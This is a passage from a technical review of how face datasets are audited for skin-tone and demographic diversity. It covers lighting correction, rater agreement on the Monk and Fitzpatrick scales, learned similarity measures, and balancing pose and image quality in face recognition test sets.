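Howard and colleagues also advise against using Fitzpatrick types, even self-reported ones. Their participants chose the description that best matched how their skin reacts to the sun. These types accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness, less than the two race categories did. The rank correlation between type and lightness was 0.51 overall but 0.23 within each racial group, so most of the link came from Black and White participants choosing different types.

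Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for White patients, and added the two darkest types in 1988. Howard and colleagues also criticize computer vision studies, including *Gender Shades*, in which raters assign a type from a photograph. The raters haven't asked the person about sunburn, so Howard and colleagues don't consider the result a Fitzpatrick type.

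That objection probably has little effect on the main result of *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru compared only the lighter and darker halves of the scale, so a rating error matters only if it moves a face from one half to the other, and the lighting in their parliamentary portraits was nearly constant. The percentages for IJB-A and Adience are less certain, because the lighting in those photographs varied much more. Race is also unlikely to predict skin tone as well elsewhere as it did in Maryland, where all the participants were Black or White.

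### Adding hue

Lightness is the part of skin colour that exposure changes most. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, recommend recording the hue angle as well:

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

Low hue angles mean redder skin and high hue angles yellower skin. A change in exposure multiplies $a^*$ and $b^*$ by the same factor, so the hue angle stays the same. In the example above, halving the light moved the ITA by 47 degrees but would not change the hue angle. When Thong and colleagues used a neural network to relight portraits from different directions and at different strengths, lightness moved by up to 6 units and the hue angle stayed stable. Their test did not vary the colour of the light, and a yellowish bulb or a green wall would shift the hue.

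Hue matters for representation because people with equally light skin can differ in hue. In the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits, lightness separated most Black and White people, but Asian people differed mainly in their yellower hue. A dataset with only Black and White people could therefore cover the whole range from light to dark and still miss many skin colours.

Thong and colleagues divided the faces in two popular portrait sets at a lightness of 60 and a hue angle of 55 degrees. In CelebAMask-HQ, 47% of the faces were light and red, and 6% were dark and yellow. In FFHQ, a set of 70,000 web portraits, the shares were 53% and 5%. A lightness of 60 is close to the border between tan and intermediate in the ITA table, so many of their "dark" faces would not count as dark under other classifications.

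Measuring hue as well as lightness does not stop exposure from distorting the lightness value. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) grouped the faces in AffectNet, a web dataset of facial expressions, by lightness and hue instead of by ITA. Bright light still made some dark skin look medium, so the paper added a rule that moves any colour within a hand-picked range of browns to the dark group. The rule corrected two borderline cases, but it can't work in general, because dark skin in bright light and lighter skin in dim light can have the same pixel values.

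The choice of grouping also changed their measure of fairness. When their expression classifier labelled a dark-skinned face as surprised, it was right 83% of the time with ITA groups and 12% with the new groups. Only 52 of the 2,864 test faces were in the new dark group, so both figures are based on very few pictures.

### Estimating the light

The simplest way to separate albedo from light is to include something of known albedo in the picture. Suppose a person stands in front of a grey wall that reflects 18% of the light. If the wall has a brightness of 0.09, the light has a strength of 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Skin with a brightness of 0.17 must then have an albedo of 0.17/0.5 = 0.34.

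Krishnapriya and colleagues used this idea on MORPH, a set of police-style portraits with an 18% grey background. They located the wall with a segmentation network, then multiplied the red, green and blue values of the whole picture so that the wall averaged 119 in each channel, on a scale from 0 to 255. This corrects for the colour of the light as well as its strength. If the wall averages (140, 130, 110), the multipliers are 0.85, 0.92 and 1.08, and a skin colour of (200, 150, 120) becomes (170, 137, 130). The correction has to be made before the background is removed, because it uses the wall.

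Most photographs contain no known reference, but the rest of the scene gives some indication of the light. Feng and colleagues used this in TRUST, a neural network that estimates a face's albedo from an ordinary photograph. It works in three steps:

- One part of the network takes the whole picture and estimates the strength and colour of the light.
- Another part takes the cropped face and estimates the directions the light comes from.
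- A third part estimates the albedo from the cropped face together with the light's estimated strength and colour.

During training, the researchers also penalised the network for estimating different lighting for faces in the same picture. Two people standing side by side are usually under the same light, so a difference in brightness between their faces is probably due to skin tone.

To test it, they rendered 206 high-quality head scans in 50 realistic lighting environments and compared the estimated ITA with the true ITA. The table shows the average error in degrees for each ITA band. DECA and MGCNet are earlier programs.

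| Method | Very light | Light | Intermediate | Tan | Brown | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECA | 9 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 39 | 84 |
| MGCNet | 20 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| TRUST, older model of face colour | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 46 |
| TRUST, balanced model of face colour | 12 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

DECA's average error of 84 degrees for dark skin is enough to shift an ITA from −45 (dark) to 39 (intermediate). TRUST's errors are much more even across skin tones, but much of that improvement came from changing the model of face colour. TRUST's error for dark skin was 46 degrees with the older model, built from 200 White people, and 18 degrees with a model built from 54 scans that cover the full range of tones.

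Using the whole picture also helped less than one would expect from the idea behind TRUST. A version that estimated the light from cropped faces alone had an average error of 14.7 degrees, against 14.2 for the full version. The full version mainly reduced the spread of errors between skin tones, from 6.6 to 2.6. Adding the scene's light without the shared-light rule or the extra input to the albedo estimate widened the spread to 11.1. An average error of 14 degrees is as wide as the light or intermediate band, so TRUST would often put a face in a neighbouring band.

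Schneider and colleagues tested TRUST on 827 portraits from the Chicago Face Database and its extensions. They extracted the skin colour in four ways, two of them with TRUST, and applied it to a virtual human, which they rendered under three kinds of light. They then compared the rendered skin's ITA with the portrait's. The median error rose steadily as skin got darker, from 12 degrees for the lightest band to 49 for the darkest. For the darkest band, the median error was 57 degrees with colours taken straight from the cheeks and 37 with the better TRUST method.

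Lighting had the largest effect on dark skin. For the darkest band, the median error was 11 degrees when the virtual light copied the light in the portrait and 54 degrees under a frontal studio light. For the two lightest bands, the error hardly depended on the lighting. Most of the darker faces moved to lighter bands. The errors include any colour changes made by the game engine, and the study had no colour meter, so they do not measure how far each portrait was from the person's real skin colour. One finding that applies directly to audits is that for 19% of the portraits, all of them from a controlled studio, the four methods did not produce a majority for any ITA band.

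Researchers can isolate the effect of lighting by using simulated skin. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) used 10,000 computer-generated close-ups of skin with known amounts of melanin, the main pigment in skin, under 18 kinds of light. With the best of three pixel-based methods, melanin alone accounted for 50% of the variation in ITA, and melanin and lighting together accounted for 72%. Lighting therefore explained more than a fifth of the variation, although the paper calls this method robust to lighting. The worst method used the lightest patch in each image, so it also picked up the brightest light.

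### How well human raters agree

People partly correct for lighting when they judge a colour, and they seem to need context to do so. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that raters agreed more on pictures of faces than on patches of bare skin. But the same context can bias them. Cook and colleagues had about 1,500 people rate photographs of eight subjects, each photographed with three cameras. The ratings corrected for some of the colour differences between cameras, but they also shifted with race and other factors unrelated to measured skin colour. They cite earlier experiments which found that people judge the lightness of a grey-scale face partly by its perceived race, and that redder lips make skin look lighter.

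Raters often disagree about the exact skin tone. Krishnapriya and colleagues asked three people to place 1,949 portraits of African-American men on a six-step scale. All three agreed on 34% of the pictures, and on 5% each gave a different answer. Showing example faces did not help, and using the grey wall to correct the colours helped only a little. After the correction, every pair of raters was within one step on at least 89% of the pictures.

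Matias and colleagues found similar agreement on the ten-step Monk scale. One annotator labelled all 3,564 people in their dataset, and two others checked 1,000 of them. Pairs of annotators chose the same step for 38.8% of people and were within one step for 88%. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.94 out of 1, partly because the check included 100 people from each step. The same one-step errors would produce a much lower coefficient in a dataset with mostly light skin.

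Rating errors of a single step on the scale make a dataset look more diverse than it is. Suppose that everyone in a dataset is a 3 on the Monk scale, and that a rater answers 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. With one rater per person, the entropy of the labels is 1.5 bits instead of zero. With the median of five raters, about 79% of people get a 3, and the entropy falls to 0.94 bits.

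Adding raters doesn't correct a bias they all share. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate 19 people on the Monk scale, once in good light and a week later in difficult light. The photographers in each country were consistent with one another in both conditions. The two groups' ratings differed significantly for three pictures, and in two of these the Indian photographers chose 3 to 5 where the Americans chose 5 to 7. These differences could be partly due to chance, given the number of pictures, but a larger study with trained annotators in five regions also found systematic differences. Schumann and colleagues recommend using raters from several regions and collecting more ratings per picture.

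They chose photographers because dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to estimate the tone of the skin under people's clothes. That makes sense in medicine, but a dataset audit usually measures how people look to others.

Software that matches pixels to the Monk scale relies on reference colours that, according to *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), come from uncalibrated lighting. The paper compared the tones 45 people chose for themselves on the scale with tones computed from evenly lit photographs, and found discrepancies. The scale is meant for perceived tone, so these discrepancies don't mean that people chose the wrong tone.

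### A network trained on whole pictures

Matias and colleagues trained a neural network, SkinToneNet, on labels of this kind. All photographs of the same person carry the same label, so the network has to learn to ignore changes in lighting. Their main score is the share of faces the network places within one Monk step of the label, with more weight on rare tones. SkinToneNet scored 90% with whole pictures and 76% with only the skin. This fits the idea that surroundings help to separate light from skin tone.

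Most of the people with tones 7 to 10 came from two source datasets, with the largest number from CASIA-Face-Africa. Part of this gap may therefore arise because a network that receives the whole picture could learn to recognise that dataset's cameras and backgrounds and label its faces as dark. The score gives the rare tones the most weight, which would amplify the effect. Matias and colleagues published heatmaps in which the network relies mainly on the face and nearby skin, which is some evidence against this. But they compared whole pictures with skin crops only on their own data. On a smaller test with ten held-out people per tone, the gap shrank to 85% with whole pictures against 80% with skin crops, and the network was slightly less accurate with whole pictures when only exact matches counted.

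They also showed that a network can rely heavily on recognizing the person. SkinToneNet's exact accuracy with whole pictures was 90% when photographs of the same people appeared in both the training and test data, but 36% on people absent from the training data. The scores below come from the version without this overlap.

| Test set | Exact step (%) | Within one step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own dataset | 43 | 87 |
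| Schumann and colleagues' photographs | 40 | 86 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26 | 71 |
| FACET | 27 | 70 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 28 |

SkinToneNet's exact accuracy on data like its training data is close to the rate at which two people agree. It is clearly lower on FACET and on Casual Conversations v2, a set of videos of paid participants. Programs that rely on colour statistics did much worse. The best one that Matias and colleagues built had an exact accuracy of 13% on Casual Conversations v2, barely better than guessing.

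### What the audit of common datasets supports

Matias and colleagues then ran SkinToneNet on widely used face datasets, including IMDB Faces, CelebA, VGGFace2, FairFace and FACET. None had a significant share of tones 6 to 10, and tone 1 was also rare. FACET and FairFace had reasonable numbers of the middle tones, 3 to 5.

With an exact accuracy of 27% on FACET, the estimated share of any single tone is unreliable. The broader finding needs less precision, because only mistakes that cross the line between 5 and 6 affect it. If the true share of darker tones is $p$, and the network recognises a fraction $h$ of them and wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of the lighter faces, the measured share is

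$$q = hp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

Suppose the audit measures 5%. If the network recognises 70% of the darker faces ($h$) and mislabels 3% of the lighter ones ($f$), the true share is 3%. If it recognises only 30% of the darker faces and never mislabels a lighter one, the true share is 17%. A poor network is therefore unlikely to hide an even split, but it could make a moderate share look very small. An auditor can estimate $h$ and $f$ by labelling a few hundred pictures from the dataset by hand.

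SkinToneNet classified almost no faces in FairFace as tones 6 to 10. This is surprising because FairFace was designed to balance racial groups, including Black people, and supplied many of the darker faces in SkinToneNet's own training data. Bright photographs may make many of FairFace's darker-skinned people look lighter, or the network may lean towards the middle tones that are most common in its training data. SkinToneNet also trained on pictures from CelebA, so its results for these two datasets are not a fully independent test.

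Studies using other methods also found a shortage of darker-skinned people in common datasets. *Gender Shades* found mostly lighter-skinned people in IJB-A and Adience, and Cabanas and colleagues put about 2% of the AffectNet test faces in their dark group. The shortage is well supported, but its exact size in each dataset is uncertain.

### Measuring skin tone before cropping

Cropping and background removal improve a visual diversity score, but they discard evidence about the lighting, such as a grey wall or other faces in the picture. Auditors should therefore estimate or label skin tone on the original photographs, and store the result with an identifier for the person, before preparing the pictures for the diversity score. If a dataset is available only as crops, the loosest crops are best for measuring skin tone.

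A program can measure skin colour from a mask of the facial skin and use the rest of the original photograph only to correct for the lighting. This limits the risk that a network labels people by their surroundings, which is greatest when backgrounds differ between groups.

Averaging measurements from several photographs of each person makes the skin tone estimate more reliable. If the lightness measured from one photograph has an error of about 10 units, the average from four photographs has an error of about 5, as long as the errors are independent. Four photographs taken on the same evening with the same phone share most of their error, so averaging them improves the estimate only a little.

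Repeated photographs also let an auditor check the measurement by comparing how much the estimated tone varies between pictures of one person with how much it varies between people. In the loosely controlled photographs from Maryland, two pictures of the same person differed in estimated tone by roughly as much as the average Black and White participants did. With measurements this noisy, much of the apparent spread of skin tones in a dataset comes from cameras and lighting.

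## Measures that use labels, example images or human judgements

Cropping, alignment and background removal reduce a visual diversity score's sensitivity to pose, background and lighting but never eliminate it. An auditor can instead build the protected attribute into the measure, using labels for each person, a few example images, or people's judgements of which faces look alike. Pose, background and lighting can still distort the result, but in different ways.

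### Labels

If each person has a label, an auditor can compute the group shares and their entropy directly. Pose and lighting then matter only if they cause wrong labels. For attributes such as age and ancestry, the best labels usually come from the people themselves, as in FHIBE.

Most face datasets lack such labels because their creators collected the pictures from the web and had no contact with the people in them. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, add that data protection law treats demographic attributes as personal information and limits their collection and use. Labelling every image for every attribute is also costly and difficult to scale, according to *Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024).

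The cost of labelling matters less for an audit than for choosing images, because a random sample is enough to estimate a group's share, whereas software needs a label on every candidate image to pick a balanced subset. If 10% of the people in a dataset have dark skin, an estimate from 400 randomly chosen people will usually fall between 7% and 13%. Estimating the share of a very small group takes a larger sample.

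Raters can label pictures when the people in them can't, but some pictures end up without a label. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, collected Google's top 100 image results for each of 96 occupations. About 620 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled them for gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, with three workers per picture. Their average agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 40% of the pictures had a majority for one of the six skin types, rising to 62% after the researchers merged the types into a lighter and a darker half. Some of the rest were cartoons or showed several people, but the raters disagreed about others. Badly lit and turned faces are probably the hardest to label, so leaving out the unlabelled pictures can shift the group shares in the same way as missed detections.

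A classifier can label every picture cheaply, but it uses the same pixels as a diversity score, so its errors depend on pose and lighting. Suppose a dataset has 90 men and 10 women, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each group when they face the camera and 30% when they turn away. The true entropy of the gender labels is 0.47 bits. If everyone faces the camera, the classifier counts 86 men and 14 women, and the entropy is 0.58 bits. If everyone turns away, it counts 66 men and 34 women, and the entropy is 0.92 bits, about twice the true value, although the people are the same.

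Errors of this size occur in practice. The gender classifier that Celis and Keswani tested was wrong for 30% of the occupation pictures but only 5% of the celebrity portraits in CelebA. They didn't test whether pose or lighting caused the difference. To measure the effect of such errors, they chose equal numbers of pictures labelled male and female, then checked the true share of people who go against the gender stereotype, meaning women in jobs held mostly by men and men in jobs held mostly by women. The share was the ideal 50% on CelebA, where the stereotypes concerned facial attributes instead of jobs, but 36% on the occupation pictures. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If 30% of a pool are women and the classifier mislabels 30% of each sex, half of the people it labels female are men, and a selection with equal numbers from each label is only 33% women.

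### Example images

Celis and Keswani's own method needs no labels for the pictures it chooses from. A person supplies a small control set, a group of example images that vary in the protected attribute, and the program looks for pictures that resemble each of them. To choose 50 pictures for an occupation, it works as follows:

1. Choose the control set. For the main result, this was 24 portraits from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with equal numbers of women and men and of each skin type.
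2. Measure the distance from every candidate picture to every control image. The researchers used feature vectors from VGG-16, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and took one minus the cosine similarity.
3. Measure each candidate's query distance, which is its average distance to ten example pictures of the occupation.
4. Put both distances on a common scale and combine them into a score for each pair of candidate and control image:

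$$\text{score} = (1-a) \times \text{query distance} + a \times \text{distance to the control image}$$

5. For each control image in turn, take the candidate with the lowest score, skipping any already taken. Two rounds supply 48 pictures, and the two best of a third round complete the set.

The weight *a* was 0.5 in the main test. At 0 the program ignores the control set, and at 1 it ignores the occupation.

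The researchers compared this with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), an older method that reduces redundancy by picking images one at a time, each time preferring one that is close to the query and far from those already picked. The table gives averages over the 96 occupations.

| Method | Against the gender stereotype (%) | Dark-skinned (%) | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own results | 30 | 16 | 0.48 |
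| Query distance only (*a* = 0) | 35 | 13 | 0.47 |
| MMR | 35 | 9 | 0.48 |
| Largest volume among relevant pictures | 39 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Control set (*a* = 0.5) | 45 | 17 | 0.38 |
| Control set only (*a* = 1) | 48 | 15 | 0.30 |

The fairest comparison for MMR is with query distance alone, because the two differ only in the penalty for redundancy. Adding that penalty left the gender balance unchanged and cut the share of dark-skinned people from 13% to 9%. Of all the methods, MMR is the closest to choosing a dataset for its visual diversity, and its results included the fewest dark-skinned people.

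Even the best of four control sets barely raised the share of dark-skinned people, to 17% from 16% in Google's results. Celis and Keswani blame the small number of dark-skinned people in the pool, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the pool had roughly 960 pictures labelled dark-skinned and the program selected only 50. With *a* = 1, the program could choose any of these pictures, and half of the control images showed dark-skinned people. Yet dark-skinned people made up only 15% of its selection, about their share of the labelled pool. VGG-16 distances therefore seem to respond only weakly to skin tone, though adding dark-skinned people to the control set did increase their share of the results.

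The gender result is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the improvement came from adding men. Women made up 35% of the method's picks, compared with 45% of Google's top 100. Combined with the shares in the table, these averages imply that women's share rose only from about 27% to 32% in male-dominated jobs, while men's share rose from about 34% to 61% in female-dominated jobs.

Similarity to the query fell from 0.48 for Google's results to 0.38 for the method's. A selection that ignores the occupation scores 0.30, so the method lost more than half of the difference between Google's results and an irrelevant set, though Celis and Keswani describe the loss in relevance as small. On CelebA, with queries such as "smiling", the loss was smaller. The share of pictures that matched the query fell from 93% to 88%, and the share that went against the stereotype rose from 8% to 23%.

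Pose and background can also largely determine the distance to a control image. Suppose the control image shows a dark-skinned woman facing the camera in front of a grey wall. One candidate is a dark-skinned woman photographed from the side on a building site, with a query distance of 0.2 and a control distance of 0.8. The other is a light-skinned man facing the camera in front of a grey wall, with distances of 0.4 and 0.3. With *a* = 0.5 the woman scores 0.50 and the man 0.35, so the program picks the man, even though the control image shows a dark-skinned woman. With *a* = 0.2 the woman scores 0.32 and the man 0.38, so the program picks the woman. Giving the control set more weight can therefore make the choice worse.

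Celis and Keswani recommend control images that differ mainly in the protected attribute, have similar backgrounds and face positions, and resemble the dataset's own pictures. The control sets for the occupations images worked poorly on CelebA. Srinivasan and colleagues object that someone therefore has to design a new control set by hand for every dataset.

Well-matched control images allow a correction that Celis and Keswani did not test. If $x$ is a picture's feature vector and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are those of two control images, all of length 1, the difference between the two similarities is

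$$x \cdot c_1 - x \cdot c_2 = x \cdot (c_1 - c_2).$$

Anything the two control vectors share, such as the effect of the grey wall, cancels out. An auditor could assign each face to the control group it resembles more, instead of using raw distances, and then compute the entropy of the counts. This would still work only if skin tone made a visible difference to the feature vectors.

### Judgements of which faces look alike

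Another way to build a measure is to ask people which faces look alike and train a network to predict their answers. Andrews and colleagues, at Sony AI, collected 638,180 judgements on 4,921 faces from FFHQ. For each judgement, a judge looked at three faces and chose the person least similar to the other two. The third face gave context for comparing any two. The instructions were to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background, and judges never had to name a race or gender. *Human-Centric Visual Diversity Auditing* (2022), an earlier version of the work, presented the judgements as a way to compare the diversity of datasets.

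The network gives each face a list of numbers that are pushed towards zero or above, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two faces is the dot product of their lists. The predicted chance that face *k* is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the face outside the most similar pair is the most likely choice. Training also penalises large numbers, so most of the 128 positions in the list end up near zero for every face, leaving 22 in the main version. Andrews and colleagues asked people to describe what changed along each of these 22, and the answers included male, female, Black, white, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young, as well as face shape, baldness and facial hair.

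They then tested how often different feature vectors predicted the odd one out. The range for SEER, the general-purpose network used for FHIBE's Vendi Scores, covers four versions.

| Source of the feature vectors | New triples of the same faces (%) | Entirely new faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgements | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| Race, sex and age labels (FairFace) | 55.9 | 51.9 |
| Face recognition (ArcFace training) | 51.6 | 46.1 |
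| SEER | 46.8–48.1 | 42.8–44.7 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |

People disagree, so even a model that always matched the majority judgement would reach only 65.5% in the first column. The network trained on judgements came close to that. SEER's low scores suggest that a Vendi Score computed from its vectors is a poor measure of how different the people in a dataset look.

Andrews and colleagues also tested the vectors as an audit tool. They drew 100 subsets of 100 pictures from datasets with known labels, each with a different balance between two groups, and used one position in the vectors at a time to estimate which subsets were most balanced. The estimates followed the true balance closely, about as well as those from networks trained on labels. The method requires choosing the relevant attribute first, because averaging over all the positions would dilute it, as with the 47 measurements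 in *Diversity in Faces*.

The judges were 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers, and the two largest nationalities were American and Indian. When the model learned how much weight each judge gave to each position, its accuracy on new faces rose to about 61%, and it fell to 53% when the researchers swapped the judges at random. A simple classifier that saw only the weights of one random American judge and one random Indian judge could tell which was which more than 85% of the time. A measure trained on these judgements therefore partly reflects the judges and their backgrounds.

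The measure has further limits for face audits. All the faces were within 30 degrees of facing the camera, so the experiments provide little evidence about strongly turned heads. Two of the positions turned out to represent smiling and neutral expressions, so the judges did not fully follow the instruction to ignore expression, and they may not have fully ignored lighting either. Skin tone has no position of its own among those that Andrews and colleagues list, so the measure is less suitable for finding missing skin tones within one racial group.

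### Google's people-diversity representation

Srinivasan and colleagues, at Google, wanted a representation of people that works for whole photographs instead of cropped faces. Their method, PATHS, starts from CoCa, a network that gives pictures and captions feature vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a bride lies near the word "bride". This allowed them to find the directions that describe people by using text:

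1. They generated phrases that combine 100 nouns, such as "doctor", with adjectives for different kinds of people, and found the 12 directions in which the phrases' vectors varied most. Keeping only these directions reduced each picture's vector from 1,408 numbers to 12.
2. They added places to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", and removed three directions associated with the background.
3. They collected judgements on 30,000 triples of pictures, again asking which person was most different, and adjusted the 12 numbers to fit the answers better.

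The first two steps left a good deal of information about the surroundings in the vectors. The researchers tested this by training simple classifiers on the vectors, some for tasks about people, such as telling female from male doctors, and some for other tasks, such as telling indoor from outdoor pictures. The AUC fell from 97% to 91% for the tasks about people and from 96% to 80% for the other tasks.

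To test PATHS, the researchers used MMR to choose nine pictures for each query, and repeated this with distances computed from different representations. Raters compared each set with the nine most relevant pictures. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters judged the people in the MMR set more diverse, minus the percentage in which they judged them less diverse. One dataset was Celis and Keswani's occupation pictures, many of which show people only at a small size or as drawings. The other, the Diverse People Dataset, is mostly close-ups and includes many kinds of people.

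| Representation used by MMR | Occupation pictures | Diverse People Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | +4 | +24 |
| Skin tone and gender from classifiers | +31 | +42 |
| CoCa, unchanged | −31 | +56 |
| Text steps only | +28 | +52 |
| Judgements only | +8 | +12 |
| PATHS | +58 | +54 |

Selecting for variety with unchanged CoCa vectors made the people in the occupation pictures less diverse, but it worked well when nearly every picture was a close-up of a person. The success of selecting for general visual diversity can therefore depend on how much else varies in the pictures. For the query "bride", selecting with classifier labels favoured pictures that also contained men, because the method rewarded variety in gender.

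The benefit of the human judgements is less certain than the table suggests. When raters compared PATHS directly with the version that used only the text steps, PATHS led by only 1 point on each dataset. The same eight annotators, two each from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, supplied the training judgements and rated the results, so the test shows only how well PATHS matches the taste of these eight people.

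The annotators' priorities are the biggest concern for an audit of skin tone. Srinivasan and colleagues gave them 100 triples in which one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. The annotators chose the person who differed in gender expression in 81 triples and the person who differed in skin tone in 11. Classifiers had assigned both attributes, so some differences in skin tone may have been slight. Even so, a measure that follows such judgements could rate a set of light-skinned men and women as more diverse than a set of women with many skin tones. The 18 experts who chose the attributes for the text phrases also left skin tone off their list of priorities, which included gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age and religion.

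### Perceived similarity when the head turns

None of these experiments varied head pose systematically. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did so in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, where they tested which networks best match human judgements. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks, including recognising people, recognising objects and reconstructing pictures. One network did inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, skin texture, pose and lighting that produced an image. The 864 participants ranked pairs of faces by similarity, and the researchers checked how well each network's distances reproduced the ranking.

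For computer-generated heads turned 45 degrees apart, the inverse rendering network and a network trained to reconstruct real photographs matched the participants' answers best. A face recognition network trained on real photographs did significantly worse, but it was the best match for photorealistic faces. Across all conditions, the inverse rendering, face recognition and object recognition networks tied for the best match. No network matched the participants' answers as closely as the participants' agreement with one another would allow.

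An auditor therefore can't choose one feature vector in advance for every dataset, and should test the candidates on pictures like those in the dataset being audited. The experiment is also an easy test of how networks handle pose, because every pair within a group that a participant ordered had the same two head angles. A network that adds a fixed distance for a 45-degree turn would produce the same order as one that ignores the turn. In a real dataset, where only some pairs differ in pose, the first network would count the turned heads as extra diversity.

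### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it needs | What it still gets wrong | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported labels | Contact with the people, and consent | People who decline to answer; noisy self-reports of skin tone | New datasets with recruited participants |
| Raters' labels | Several raters per picture, from more than one region | Disagreement, shared biases, unlabelled pictures | Audits of web datasets, on a random sample |
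| Classifier labels | A hand-labelled sample to measure the errors | Errors that change with pose and lighting | Datasets too large for raters, after correcting for the errors |
| Control set | A few matched example images | Matches based on pose or background; weak response to skin tone | Choosing images when nobody may label them |
| Similarity judgements | A network trained on many judgements | The judges' own priorities; strongly turned heads | Comparing overall variety in appearance |

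Raters' labels on a random sample are usually the best way to check whether a dataset contains enough people with dark skin. They measure skin tone itself, and repeated ratings show how uncertain the labels are. Measures without labels are more useful for choosing images or for finding kinds of variety that nobody thought to label.

Checking a measure that works without labels still requires some labelled images. An auditor can use a few hundred to build small sets with 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50 splits between lighter and darker skin, first with similar poses and backgrounds and then with varied ones. The score should rise as the split becomes more even, and the sets should rank in the same order in both versions.

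## Balancing pose, lighting and image quality across groups

Equal group counts do not make groups comparable if one group's photographs are darker, blurrier or taken from worse angles than another's. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs from each of two groups, with 80 frontal photographs in group A and only 40 in group B. A face recognition program fails on 2% of frontal photographs and 10% of turned ones, regardless of group. Its error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% for group A and 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8% for group B. The rate is nearly twice as high for group B, but the whole difference comes from head pose. Differences in image conditions can also hide a real gap, if the group that the program handles worse has better photographs.

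### Datasets that balance only the counts

Many standard test sets are mostly White. In five that Karpukhin and colleagues labelled with a classifier, White people made up 63% to 88% of the pairs. Researchers responded by building datasets with equal groups. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023) examines three of them.

Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), DemogPairs and BUPT-Balancedface balance the number of people per group, but none controls head pose, brightness or image quality. BFW has 20,000 images of 800 people, 100 for each combination of sex and four ethnic categories. According to *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), the people came from VGGFace2. Classifiers proposed members for each group from names and faces, random sampling limited each person to 25 images, and four experts checked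 the result. DemogPairs, by Hupont and Fernández (2019), has 10,800 images of 600 people in six groups. BUPT-Balancedface, a training set, has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 for each of four races.

Drawing images at random keeps whatever mix of pose, lighting and image quality each group had in the source. *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2022) nonetheless reasons that the groups in IDS, its test set grouped by skin tone, differ significantly only in skin colour because each group's images were collected at random. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still describes equal numbers of people and images across groups as a way to reduce confounding.

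Wu and Bowyer found that face brightness in the three datasets ran from below 10 to above 220 on a scale from 0 to 255. But they plotted each dataset as a whole, so their results don't show whether brightness differs between groups. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) gives direct evidence of a group difference in BUPT-Balancedface, where Indian and Asian faces fill much more of the picture than African and Caucasian ones. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the dataset's original source contained only about 2,000 Indian and 5,000 Asian people, so its creators added more. These are the two groups with larger faces, so the added images probably caused the difference.

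### Controlling the conditions

Wu and Bowyer built an alternative called BA-test (for "bias aware") from VGGFace2. They used these steps:

1. Drop about a million images that scored 0.3 or less on FaceQnet, a network that predicts how useful a face image is for recognition.
2. Drop 124,632 blurry images.
3. Drop 562,036 images in which the head turns, nods or tilts more than 20 degrees from a frontal position. This left 1,286,240 images.
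4. Compare the feature vectors of all images filed under the same person and drop 49,468 outliers, which probably show someone else.
5. Label sex, race and age with a classifier, and give each person the sex and race that most of their images received.
6. Keep only images whose facial skin has an average brightness between 115.86 and 198.75. Also drop images with a score below 20 on MagFace, another quality measure, images in which the face fills less than a fifth of the picture, and people labelled 50 or older, who were too rare in some groups.

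The result has 177,227 images of 8,321 people, about 6% of the original images. The filters after step 4 removed more than a million images, but Wu and Bowyer don't say how many each one removed.

They then measured false match rates, the share of pairs of different people that a program mistakes for one person. For each dataset, they chose the similarity threshold that gave White men the same false match rate as in the other datasets, and applied it to every group. They included a random sample of VGGFace2 with as many people and images as BA-test, but didn't control its pose, lighting or image quality.

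| Group | BFW | Random VGGFace2 sample | BA-test | People in BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 3,631 |
| White women | 0.0080 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 | 2,865 |
| Black men | 0.0161 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 | 577 |
| Black women | 0.0357 | 0.0314 | 0.0302 | 188 |
| Indian men | 0.0323 | 0.0174 | 0.0141 | 244 |
| Indian women | 0.0334 | 0.0273 | 0.0251 | 251 |
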